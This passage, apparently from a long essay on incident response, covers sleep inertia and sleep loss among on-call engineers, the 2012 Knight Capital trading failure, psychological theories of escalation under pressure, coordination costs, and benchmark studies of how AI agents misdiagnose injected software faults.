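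YP's actions that evening give only slight support for this account. He returned to emptying the data directory, which had not solved the problem before. But he had a new reason for doing it, and each earlier failure had led him to try a different setting. An engineer whose response to feedback was severely blunted would probably have varied his approach less.

Tiredness can also make people doubt beliefs that are correct. One student in Fucci's experiment reported that he easily came to doubt code he would normally have understood. A responder in that state might abandon a good diagnosis, or decide that a program is broken when it is only waiting. One student's comment is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to attribute every error by a tired person to fixation.

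### The first minutes after waking

Sleep inertia matters for the engineer whose phone wakes her at 02:36, but it could not have affected YP, who had been awake all evening.

The University of Colorado at Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation* describes a 2006 experiment in which Adam Wertz, Kenneth Wright and colleagues measured the effects of grogginess after waking in nine volunteers. The volunteers slept eight hours a night for six nights in a laboratory and practised a test, adding pairs of two-digit numbers, hundreds of times. They did worst in the first three minutes after waking, when they performed worse than they did after more than 24 hours without sleep. The most severe effects had generally gone within ten minutes, though traces often lasted for up to two hours.

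Nine people is a very small sample, and adding numbers is far simpler than diagnosing an outage. But these were healthy people waking after a full night, and an engineer's circumstances are usually worse. A night-time page can combine three things that *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* lists as making sleep inertia worse: waking from deep sleep, having slept too little beforehand, and waking between about 03:00 and 05:00, for someone who normally sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00.

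Researchers disagree about how long sleep inertia lasts and how much it harms thinking. Some studies find that people recover within minutes, while others find that they need two hours. In *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, researchers tested people after six and a half hours of sleep and found effects that lasted well over two hours. People felt much less alert, but their thinking was only modestly worse, and their performance dropped more on the easier tasks than on a demanding memory task. The researchers had hoped blue-enriched light would wake people up faster, but it made little difference.

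If the worst grogginess does pass in ten minutes, an engineer with Google's 30-minute response target could wait that long before changing anything. Under the five-minute target, a ten-minute wait would use up most of the downtime allowed for the quarter.

The ticket shop's engineer opened her laptop four minutes after the page and restarted the servers more than ten minutes later. Sleep inertia would have affected her judgement of how serious the problem was, and perhaps her first theory, more than the repair.

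On-call duty can also disturb sleep when the phone never rings. In the pilot study *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances*, researchers told people in a sleep laboratory that they were "on call" and had to react to sounds during the night. People given this instruction woke more often and spent more of the night awake, even when the researchers played no sounds. An earlier experiment by Wuyts and colleagues had found the same effects, but its participants also took longer to fall asleep and rated their sleep as worse. The pilot study reproduced neither of those results. If the newer finding is right, people may sleep badly on call without realising it.

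*Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?* describes three larger simulations that researchers ran in Adelaide, Australia, with 24 people in each. Each person spent four nights in the laboratory. On two of those nights, the researchers announced 45 minutes before bedtime that the person was on call. They let everyone sleep from 23:00 to 07:00 and made the "call" only at the end. This is a good way to isolate the effect of expecting a call, but it can't show how well someone diagnoses a fault after being woken at three in the morning.

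### Programmers after a night without sleep

Most sleep experiments use simple tasks so that researchers can score them precisely. Fucci and colleagues instead gave real programming work to 45 final-year computer science students at the University of Basilicata in Italy. Of these, 23 agreed to stay awake all night and 22 slept as usual. At nine the next morning, they all had 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a children's word game that moves letters around. The researchers then ran 13 hidden checks on each program.

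The task was hard for both groups. The rested students' programs passed an average of 29 percent of the 13 checks, or between three and four, and the sleep-deprived students' programs passed 14 percent, or about two.

The 14 percent comes from 15 of the 23 students who were supposed to stay up. Fucci and colleagues excluded the other eight because at least one of their scores on the vigilance test was better that morning than on an earlier, rested day, which raised doubts about whether they had stayed awake. Excluding them could have exaggerated the effect by removing people who coped well, but the average was 15 percent when the researchers included all 23.

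A more serious weakness is that the students chose their own groups, because the university could not force them to stay awake. Those who volunteered to lose a night's sleep might have differed from the others in motivation or in how they usually slept. The groups had similar grades and programming experience, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. Every student also knew which group they were in, so the tired students may have expected to do badly and tried less hard. Six of the sleep-deprived students, but only one of the rested ones, completed none of the programming steps the researchers tracked.

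The sleep-deprived students also did less programming work overall and less often wrote a test before the code it checks, as they had learned to do. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In an analysis they had not planned, they found that tired students spent a larger share of their edits correcting slips such as mistyped names.

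The drop in quality was large enough to take seriously, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger than a half. But the experiment tested beginners writing new code, while responders mostly read other people's systems and decide what to change. Experienced engineers may also have habits that students don't yet have, which could protect them from error when tired or make it easier to type a familiar command into the wrong window.

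### What is known about on-call engineers

*The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* reports estimates that between 17 and 25 percent of workers in Australia, the United States and Europe have some on-call duties. Information technology is one of the fields that depend on such work.

*The Cost of Inadequate Sleep among On-Call Workers in Australia* reports a survey of 211 on-call workers from various fields. Eighty percent said they regularly slept less than seven hours when on call, and 66 percent said the same about ordinary working days, so most were short of sleep even without on-call duty. The figures rely on workers' memories of their own sleep, and the survey was not specific to software.

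Studies of security staff, who respond to attacks on computer systems, are closer to outage work. *Cyber Exodus* (2026), a study of burnout among security workers, summarises several of them. Nepal and colleagues found in 2024 that burnout among security responders was linked to heavy demands and poor sleep, and that the unpredictable timing of incidents was a leading source of stress. In another survey that year, 44 percent of 50 security practitioners reported severe work-related stress and burnout. These surveys are evidence that the work wears people down, but they do not show that tired responders make worse decisions. People under severe strain may also be more willing than others to answer a survey about it.

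Google caps on-call duty at a quarter of an engineer's time. With two people always on call for a week at a time, a team in one place needs at least eight engineers to stay within that cap. Google also allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because it found that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing it, writing the postmortem and fixing the underlying bugs. It wants most shifts to have no incidents.

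The two-incident limit is meant to control workload, and it protects against tiredness only indirectly. An engineer could answer alerts at 01:00 and 04:00, lose most of a night's sleep and still be within the limit. GitLab's evening would probably have been within it too, because Google counts alerts with the same root cause as one incident, and the overload had caused the replication failure.

Google addresses lost sleep more directly by placing teams in different time zones, so that each covers its own daytime. The company says that night shifts harm people's health, and that this arrangement keeps each team small enough for everyone to stay in practice. An engineer who is rarely on call loses touch with the system and may become overconfident or underconfident, so Google wants everyone to take a turn at least once or twice a quarter. Handing work between distant teams requires extra coordination,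 and a small company may not have enough engineers to do it.

Google also warns about a kind of fatigue that more sleep would not fix. Engineers who receive unimportant alerts every hour start to pay less attention to all alerts, including serious ones. Removing the unimportant alerts would solve this.

A short nap after a long night may not be enough to make an engineer fit to resume repairing a database. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, people slept for three hours after going without sleep. On the harder of two reaction tasks, they still took in information poorly, and they also needed less evidence before committing to an answer.

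There may be no published study that measures both how responders slept and how well they handled an outage. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), which analysed 30 incidents from interviews and public reports, noted that academics have paid little attention to outage response of any kind. The argument that tiredness makes outages worse therefore relies on laboratory results combined with stories like GitLab's.

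Comparing engineers' sleep-tracker data with the length of their outages would not be enough to show that tiredness prolongs outages. A difficult outage keeps people awake, so engineers would be more tired in long outages even if tiredness did no harm. Night outages also differ from daytime ones because fewer colleagues are available and companies usually release less new code.

A company could get a clearer answer from its emergency drills. Google already holds a multi-day disaster exercise every year. Volunteer engineers could each face injected faults of similar difficulty on a test system, some at 15:00 and some after being woken by a call at 03:30, in random order. The experimenters could record how long each engineer kept to a wrong diagnosis after a repair failed. They could also have half the engineers wait ten minutes after waking before starting, to separate the effects of sleep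 inertia from those of lost sleep.

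## Knight Capital in 2012, and pressure from customers and executives

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. While looking for the cause, its engineers made a change that spread the fault from one server to seven others. The fault appeared when the market opened on a Wednesday morning, so lost sleep is unlikely to explain their mistake. The pressure was financial, and the cost of each minute is unusually well documented.

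Most of the public evidence comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed an investigation by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings and paid $12 million, according to an SEC press release (2013). The investigators wanted to know whether Knight had adequate controls, so the order describes the company's systems in detail but includes very little about what the engineers were thinking.

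### One server out of eight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A program called SMARS took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Both used the same flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. The flag sent the order to the new programme on servers with the new code, but switched on Power Peg on servers with the old code.

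Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier step in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders without limit if anyone switched it on.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it.

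At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders in a continuous stream. 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

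Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The positions were building up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped the trading when the account passed it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

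The technology team tried several times to fix the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

Removing the new code was a natural thing to try, because the trouble had begun on the first day customers used it and going back to an earlier version is usually fairly safe. Knight's old code had run on live servers for years, but nobody had been setting the flag. The engineers restored the old code but let the flagged orders continue, a combination Knight had not tested since it moved the counting.

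Comparing the eight servers would have suggested that the new code was not at fault. If it had been, the seven servers that had it should have misbehaved, and the one without it should have worked normally. The SEC does not say whether the engineers knew which server was sending the orders.

### What a minute's delay costs

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute. The actual rate must have varied, because Knight took most of its loss when it got rid of the shares, and the rollback made the problem worse partway through. But the average is good enough to work out when an engineer in that position should hurry.

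Let L be the loss per minute and t the number of minutes spent checking before acting. Checking improves the chance of choosing the right action by some amount, which we can call d. Let H be the extra harm that a wrong action would do. Waiting pays only if

d × H > L × t.

Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute; the other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an engineer is about to remove the new code and has a 60 percent chance of being right. Comparing the software on all eight servers would raise that chance to 90 percent, and a wrong action would cost an extra $100 million. The check is therefore worth 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million. She should do it if it takes less than about three minutes. A two-minute check would cost about $20 million in delay, while a five-minute check would cost about $51 million, so in that case she should act at once.

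If she could undo a wrong action almost immediately, so that it cost only $10 million, the same check would be worth $3 million, and it would make sense only if it took less than about 18 seconds. Skipping the check also makes sense when it is unlikely to change her mind, because d is then close to zero.

GitLab's engineer was in the opposite position when he deleted the wrong directory. Spending longer on the spare copy would have done GitLab little harm, while a mistaken delete command could destroy its data, so even a slow check of which server he was using would have been worthwhile.

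It is tempting to conclude that Knight's enormous losses justified skipping checks that a smaller company should make. That depends on where the harm of a wrong action comes from. Knight would lose roughly an extra $100 million if a wrong repair doubled the rate of loss and the engineers took ten minutes to notice and reverse it. In that case H is 10 × L, and the condition for waiting becomes

d × 10 × L > L × t.

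L appears on both sides and cancels out. With d at 0.3, whether the company is losing $10 million a minute or $1,000, the engineer should be willing to spend up to three minutes checking. A high cost of delay favours haste only when the harm of a wrong action doesn't rise with it. For example, a restart might destroy some log files, whose value doesn't depend on how fast the company is losing money.

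All of this assumes that the engineer must either attempt a repair or wait while the losses continue. Knight could also have disconnected SMARS from the market, which would have ended the faulty trading before anyone knew the cause. Suppose the business lost while disconnected was worth $100,000 a minute. A check worth $30 million would then justify a delay of up to 300 minutes, instead of three. This is the practical case for mitigating before diagnosing, since stopping the loss gives engineers time to think carefully. Knight's costliest error that morning may have been attempting any repair while SMARS was still connected.

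Real responders have to estimate d, and a fixated responder will estimate it badly. If the engineer believes she is 95 percent likely to be right, she will think checking can improve her chances by at most 5 percentage points, so the check will seem worth no more than $5 million, or about half a minute of delay. If her real chance of being right is 60 percent, she will act too soon even though her arithmetic is correct.

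### Why responders take stronger action

People under pressure sometimes take stronger or less reversible actions even when waiting would work better. Psychologists have proposed several explanations based on studies outside software.

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw studied what people do after their own decision turns out badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he had 240 business students play an executive who gives research money to one of two divisions of a company. Some chose the division themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told them how the division had performed and gave them another $20 million to split between the two. Students whose own choice had failed gave the same division about $13 million on average, compared with about $8 million to $10 million in the other groups.

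Staw called this escalation of commitment and explained it as an attempt to justify the earlier decision. A struggling division may need more research money, but that doesn't explain why students gave less when a predecessor had chosen the division. The money was imaginary, though, and the students had much longer to think than an engineer does in an outage.

Staw's students put more into the same course of action, much as a responder might restart ten servers after restarting one had failed. His account of escalation of commitment explains that behavior better than it explains a switch to an unrelated, more drastic repair. It also predicts that the engineer who chose a repair should persist with it longer than a colleague who takes over halfway through, which a company could test.

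Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a different mechanism in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that people under threat take in less information and rely on well-practised responses, and that organisations under threat let fewer people make decisions. A practised response can work well against a familiar threat, but it does harm if the situation has changed. They based the theory on existing studies of stressed individuals, groups and organisations and did not test it in a new experiment. The theory predicts that responders under threat will move from mild remedies to drastic ones only if that is already their habit.

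In *The Human Toll of Incidents & Ways To Mitigate It*, Kyle Lexmond describes an outage that fits this account fairly well. Lexmond, now an engineer at Meta, was a junior engineer at another company when about half the machines in one group of servers went down. It looked like a power failure, so he followed the written procedure for one. About five minutes after each apparent recovery, the servers failed again. He did not rule out power as the cause until this had happened three times. He says he was so focused on the task that he did not notice that different servers were failing each time, or that the problem was spreading.

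After six hours, milder measures such as dropping some requests had not worked, and the team was discussing a "nuclear option" of shutting out all traffic, restarting the service and slowly letting requests back in. They tried it in two regions and it failed in both. Then one of the system's original builders, who had moved to another team, joined the call. He made a much milder change to the servers' health checks, so that every server always reported itself healthy, which spread the traffic evenly. Recovery started within five minutes of the release. Lexmond was recalling the outage years later, and his attention was divided because he was also trying to catch a plane that day.

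People may also prefer doing something to waiting. Michael Bar-Eli, Ofer Azar and colleagues looked for this preference in *Action Bias Among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (2007), a study of 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre of the goal about 6 percent of the time. When they did, they stopped a third of the kicks, compared with 13 or 14 percent when they dived. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that conceding a goal feels worse after standing still, because everyone expects a goalkeeper to dive.

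The high save rate for staying put is less certain than it sounds, because goalkeepers stayed put for only about 18 of the 286 kicks (6 percent) and saved roughly six of them. Kickers would also stop aiming at the centre if goalkeepers stood still more often.

Still, an engineer who watches a graph for ten minutes while customers complain is in a similar position to a goalkeeper who doesn't move. She may be right to wait, but she will find that hard to defend if the outage continues.

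In other experiments, people preferred not to act. Ilana Ritov, one of the goalkeeper researchers, and Jonathan Baron reported in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990) that many people would refuse a vaccine that could itself kill a child, even if it lowered the child's overall risk of death. At Apollo 13's mission control, Lunney stalled before closing a valve that he could not easily reopen. People seem to lean towards whichever choice they expect others to blame them for less, which may be acting at one company and waiting at another.

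### Which explanation fits Knight

Escalation of commitment doesn't explain the rollback well, because engineers trying to justify their new code would have defended it, and Knight's team removed it. The theory might explain why Knight stayed connected to the market for so long, but a simpler reason, according to the SEC, was that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no guidance for staff on handling a serious incident.

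Threat rigidity fits better, because returning to the previous version is one of the most practised responses in software. Narrowed attention would also explain why nobody used the 97 emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened, but that explanation isn't needed, because staff did not usually read those emails on calm days either.

Knight rolled back the code without knowing the cause of the problem. To call that action bias, we would have to show that waiting was better, and with Knight losing $10 million a minute, a short wait could easily have been worse.

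An ordinary misdiagnosis explains the rollback without any of these theories. The engineers may have reasoned that only the new code had changed. The release had caused the trouble, but the fault was on the server that the release had missed.

The SEC doesn't say when the rollback happened, who proposed it, whether anyone objected or what the team had tried before. The rollback may not have been an escalation, because we don't know that milder actions came first. Roblox's published sequence of repairs is much better evidence about escalation. Knight's chat logs, if they survive, might settle these questions. They could show, for example, whether the team had compared the servers and ignored the result or had never thought to compare them.

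### Requests for updates and a time of recovery

Lexmond says he felt pressure from pride in his own service, from not wanting to let down the people who relied on it, and from the damage to the company's reputation. Other people can add to each of these pressures by asking questions, whereas urgency reaches an AI agent only as text in its context.

Laura Maguire, a researcher who worked with the SNAFUcatchers consortium, has studied how those questions burden responders. In a 2019 article in the magazine ACM Queue, she describes an outage that began at 9:22 a.m., when a user asked in a chat channel whether others were seeing errors. Within minutes, 40 people had confirmed it. Within seven minutes, the responders had proposed eight explanations and discarded five. Within ten, they had also been in contact with a channel of 4,700 users, asked three other support teams for help and assembled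 a group of ten.

Maguire calls the extra work "costs of coordination". In the slides for a later talk, *Adaptive Choreography & other tales of the secret lives of SREs* (2020), Maguire defines them as the additional mental effort, load and delay that people take on to work together. Bringing in one more expert, for instance, means working out which skills are missing, finding out who has them and is available, contacting that person, waiting for a reply, arranging access to the tools and explaining what has happened so far. This is trivial on a quiet day, but during an outage it takes attention away from the fault.

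This complicates the advice to bring in a newcomer to break a fixation. The newcomer needs a briefing, often from the engineer who knows the most. Maguire notes that newcomers otherwise have to search a long chat log for the theories still under consideration. Specialists also tend to arrive late, when the outage is already severe and there is the least time to brief them.

An audience adds to responders' mental load. Several hundred people may watch an incident's chat channel, according to *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response* (2019), a summary of Maguire's doctoral research. Watching helps other teams see when they will be needed, but the audience can distract responders so much that they move to a private channel. Maguire considers this a sensible way to protect difficult thinking, provided that someone carries the results back to the main group, although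 postmortems often describe it as a breach of procedure.

Many companies put one person, an incident commander, in charge of coordination. Maguire argues that this works for routine outages but can create a bottleneck in hard ones, because the commander must direct people while keeping up with the technical problem. Her doctoral research covered 62 cases at four organisations. Maguire (2020) says in the summary of a talk on that research, *The Secret Lives of SREs*, that incident command can slow the resolution of an outage. Lexmond, by contrast, wishes he had called in an incident manager much earlier in his eight-hour outage, so that he would not have had to answer every newcomer himself. Both could be right, because someone who only answers questions relieves the engineers, but someone who must approve every step may delay them.

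Requests for updates slow the diagnosis. If the one engineer working on it stops for three minutes in every fifteen to write a report, an hour's work takes 75 minutes, plus the time she needs to recover her train of thought. One of Maguire's slides, which is an illustration and not data, shows a responder's crowded thoughts during an outage, including an angry email from the chief executive asking what is going on. Such an email would be hard to leave unanswered.

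Updates can also save work. In the 9:22 outage, the responders sent a notice to more than 77,000 users within about three minutes of the first report, to slow the flood of reports. People who know that a company has noticed a problem have less reason to report it, so a short early notice may save more time than it takes to send, even if it contains no diagnosis.

Executives and customers usually want to know when the service will be back, but responders can't give an honest estimate until they have a diagnosis. At Roblox, a forecast based on the first theory, that slow hardware was the cause, would have been wrong by days. Once GitLab's engineers had found a usable copy of their data, they could work out a recovery time from the copy's size and the speed of the disks.

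An early estimate may also distort the response. An engineer who has promised recovery by 11:00 has publicly committed herself to the repair behind that estimate, and Staw's experiment suggests that such a commitment makes people slower to abandon a failing approach. As 11:00 nears, she may also be drawn to a faster, riskier action. Both effects are plausible, but Maguire's article only describes executives demanding details or restoration, without measuring how those demands change what responders do. A responder can reduce both risks by promising a time for the next update instead of for recovery, or by making the forecast conditional, such as ten minutes if the restart works and unknown if it doesn't.

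Lexmond says the pressure rises immediately when the most senior executives join a response. He would have the incident manager talk to them privately, away from the main channel, so that the people investigating can keep working.

### What executives can usefully decide

Some choices in an outage depend on authority rather than technical knowledge. Allspaw, who studied the Etsy outage, uses the term "sacrifice decision" for giving up something of value to protect something more important. His *Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents* gives the example of temporarily reducing the encryption of data sent between two data centres so that a lagging copy can catch up. An engineer may know how to do this in a minute, but it puts customers and the company's legal position at risk, and she may have no authority to accept that risk for them.

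Allspaw also describes a stock exchange that stopped trading for several hours during the working day. Thomas Farley, president of the New York Stock Exchange during its 2015 halt, defended the decision by saying, "My first concern was do no harm during the day". He said the halt affected investors relatively little because they could still trade the same shares elsewhere. Knight faced a similar choice in 2012 and stayed connected.

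Companies rarely write publicly about such decisions. In their conference talk *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines*, Maguire and Nash (2024) describe searching more than 10,000 public incident reports from nearly 600 organisations. They found two results each for "tradeoff" and "sacrifice", and 101 for "disable". One of the clearer examples came from the workplace chat company Slack. During an outage in 2022, its engineers limited new connections so that the service would recover for people who were already connected, knowing that others would probably be shut out.

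Maguire and Courtney Nash, who runs the collection, then gave 27 people a written scenario that unfolded in stages. In it, a late software change contained a bug, and other services kept using unredacted information, which broke a new law. The problem later became public. About two-thirds of the participants were engineers without management duties, a fifth were managers, and the rest, perhaps four people, were senior leaders.

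Some participants wanted executives kept at a distance. One said that senior management could have a "chilling effect" and confuse who was in charge. This participant preferred to discuss the options with managers in private. Another would keep executives informed but probably not have them in the room. Their presence could affect diagnosis as well as morale, because an engineer with a correct guess but little evidence for it, as Bob had at Etsy, might not share it if a director were reading the channel.

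But as the scenario grew worse, participants became more willing to involve other roles and considered a wider range of stopgaps. One suggested paying fines for a while and reporting the violations to the regulators, which no on-call engineer could commit a company to doing. Another thought lawyers might halt the response, but might also help it move forward if the incident commander asked them narrow questions.

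The participants had volunteered and classified their own seniority, and Maguire and Nash suspect that the length of the exercise put off senior leaders. Participants were also describing what they would do, with no real customers waiting. The study is therefore better evidence of what engineers worry about than of how executives behave. In *Navigating Tradeoffs in Software Failures* (2025), Maguire and Fred Hebert, a reliability engineer, argue that engineers get little help in learning to recognise these choices and make the necessary sacrifices. They examine the problem through a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined incident. Such rehearsals would let executives and engineers find out in advance who may authorise what.

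An executive can also decide before an outage when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on this, which would have authorised the sacrifice in advance. Knight could also have left the decision to software. It built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. If an automatic control had enforced the $2 million limit on the account where those positions were gathering, it might have stopped the trading within seconds, and the engineers could have looked for the cause without losing $10 million a minute.

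## AI agents diagnosing injected faults

Researchers can give an AI remediation agent the same injected fault many times and read every command it issues, whereas Knight's engineers faced their fault only once. Clark and colleagues used this approach in SREGym, their test system of 90 problems. In each problem, a small working application, such as a hotel booking site, serves simulated customers, and the experimenters break something, such as a network setting, a password or a disk. The agent has 30 minutes to diagnose and repair the fault.

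The team tested four pairs of agent and model. Stratus, an agent designed for outage work, ran with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and separately with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The other two pairs used general programming agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Every pair attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with unrelated disturbances, for 270 runs in each condition. Two disturbances occurred every five minutes and cleared up by themselves. For example, a program might crash and restart, or the network might drop some messages.

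Software checked whether the application had recovered. Sonnet 4.6 scored each written diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions comparing it with the known fault, and a diagnosis needed seven yeses to pass. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the tested models, which is a little worrying, but a human expert agreed with its verdict on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis: quiet | Correct diagnosis: disturbed | Successful mitigation: quiet | Successful mitigation: disturbed | Both: quiet | Both: disturbed |
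|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Disturbances lowered the diagnosis rate of every pair. Three pairs lost about ten percentage points, which for Claude Code means 27 fewer correct diagnoses in 270 runs. Kimi K2.5 lost only six points, which could easily be due to chance. Mitigation rates hardly changed, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, whose rate fell by 17 points. The team found that this agent often ran out of time when there were disturbances.

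Most of the 90 problems resemble those in earlier tests, but 13 involve rarer faults, such as failing disks and overloads that sustain themselves after their trigger has gone. The four pairs got both the diagnosis and the repair right in only 10 to 28 percent of quiet runs on these 13 problems. Disturbances did not consistently make results on them worse. Claude Code's correct diagnoses rose from 15 to 20 out of 39, though 13 problems are too few to conclude much from the increase.

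The researchers read the records of the runs and found that all the agents searched greedily, taking the first plausible abnormality as the fault. In a system without disturbances, that abnormality is often the fault, which helps explain how a greedy agent can still diagnose 70 percent of problems. With disturbances, the first abnormality may be unrelated to the outage. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it had nothing to do with the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

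### The wrong database password

In one of the problems, the experimenters set an invalid password on Valkey, a database, while the application was running. A program that depended on the database could no longer log in, so it crashed.

An agent investigating the crash would find that the program had a low memory limit. Programs crash when they exceed their memory limit, so memory was a reasonable first guess. The agent would also see that a small helper program had successfully tested a network connection to the database before the main program started, yet the main program then failed to connect to the same database.

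The database was running and the network could reach it, but the program still could not use it. A wrong password would produce this combination, but a memory shortage would not be expected to. The agents still often blamed memory. In one run, the agent several times mentioned the command that sets the database's password as a possible cause, then submitted the memory explanation.

This behaviour meets the definition of fixation, because the agent kept its diagnosis even though evidence already in its context favoured the other explanation. The low memory limit was also weaker evidence than it looked, because some of these test applications have low limits even when nothing is wrong with them.

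Clark and colleagues suggest that once an agent has written down a possible diagnosis, the model interprets later evidence as support for it and stops producing alternatives. This is plausible because the model generates each step from text that includes its earlier diagnosis. SREGym may encourage the effect by requiring a written diagnosis before the repair. But the team did not test this explanation. A test would remove the diagnosis from the context and check whether the agent then handled the same evidence differently. The password case is therefore good evidence that an agent can behave like a fixated person, but weak evidence about the cause.

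Other wrong answers in SREGym came from agents ending their search too early rather than dismissing evidence they had found. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed. Stratus blamed a low memory limit in another part of the shop, and Claude Code blamed the software that records traces. Neither agent inspected the front end in any of its runs.

In the disk problem, the agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic and the application's handling of errors. No agent suggested checking the disk in any of the nine quiet runs. Taken together, the runs look like the "everything but this" pattern of human fixation, although any one agent may have considered only some of those causes.

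An agent can also invent a cause. In one overload problem, a bad setting made programs clean up their memory far too often. One agent noticed an unexplained gap of about 300 milliseconds between two programs, concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction, and proposed repairs for the rule, which did not exist.

### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 often repaired the system even after misdiagnosing the fault. Out of every 100 quiet runs, it diagnosed the fault correctly in about 62 and repaired the system in 55 of those. It misdiagnosed the fault in the other 38 and still repaired the system in 24 of them. About three in ten of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis.

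Across all pairs and conditions, agents succeeded in 68 to 89 percent of repairs after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one. Clark and colleagues take this difference as a sign that diagnosis guides repair. It probably does, but some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair, so some of the difference would exist even if agents ignored their diagnoses.

Agents rescued these repairs in two ways. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the fault, much as the ticket shop's engineer restarted her servers. At other times, after a repair failed, the agent formed a new hypothesis and tried again, and only this second kind of rescue is evidence against fixation.

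In quiet runs, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. During the repair, it also issued about 66 commands to inspect the system after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 after a correct one. An agent that kept its first theory regardless of the results would have had little reason to inspect the system so much. But the agent may not have tested a new idea with each attempt, and a person stuck on "this and nothing else" also makes many attempts. Stratus's ordinary software also caused some of the retries, because it undoes a failed repair and makes the agent try again.

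The gap nearly vanished when there were disturbances, with an average of 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.55 after a correct one. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent was less responsive to failure, because it was often running out of time and may never have reached a third attempt. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 showed almost no gap in either condition, so the encouraging result comes from one agent with one model in a system without disturbances.

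### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

SREGym's account of greedy diagnosis relies on examples. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, tried to count such failures. They ran six models 48,000 times on recorded alerts from two test applications with about 300 known faults between them. In some runs, the model received all the information at once, and in others it could look things up step by step, either freely or after writing a plan. The model had to name three possible causes in order of likelihood.

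The researchers studied 170 of the answers and sorted the errors into 16 kinds. OpenAI's GPT-5 then used this list to label 3,073 runs.

| Group | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; putting cause and effect in an impossible time order; claiming a causal link without support; relying on too little evidence; anchoring on one hypothesis; drawing a fallacious inference; contradicting itself |
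| Diagnosing software | Misreading a measurement; blaming the part that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a program without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| Managing the investigation | Failing to update a belief; treating an imagined result as real; speculating at length; repeating itself without progress; making arithmetic errors |

Two of these kinds of failure resemble fixation. "Anchoring" means settling on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives, and "failing to update" means keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts. Both were associated with wrong answers, as were repetition and arbitrary choice of evidence. When GPT-5 found any one of these four failures, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower than when that failure was absent, a relative reduction of at least 45 percent.

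The difficulty of the fault could explain that association by itself. If the decisive evidence is obscure, a model is more likely both to stay with its first idea and to get the answer wrong. Such figures are easy to misread. In the same study, runs in which a model blamed the part showing the symptom were *more* likely to contain a correct answer, because the model had to offer three causes and could make this mistake in its third guess after getting the first one right. To show that anchoring causes wrong answers, someone would have to prevent it in some runs and compare the results.

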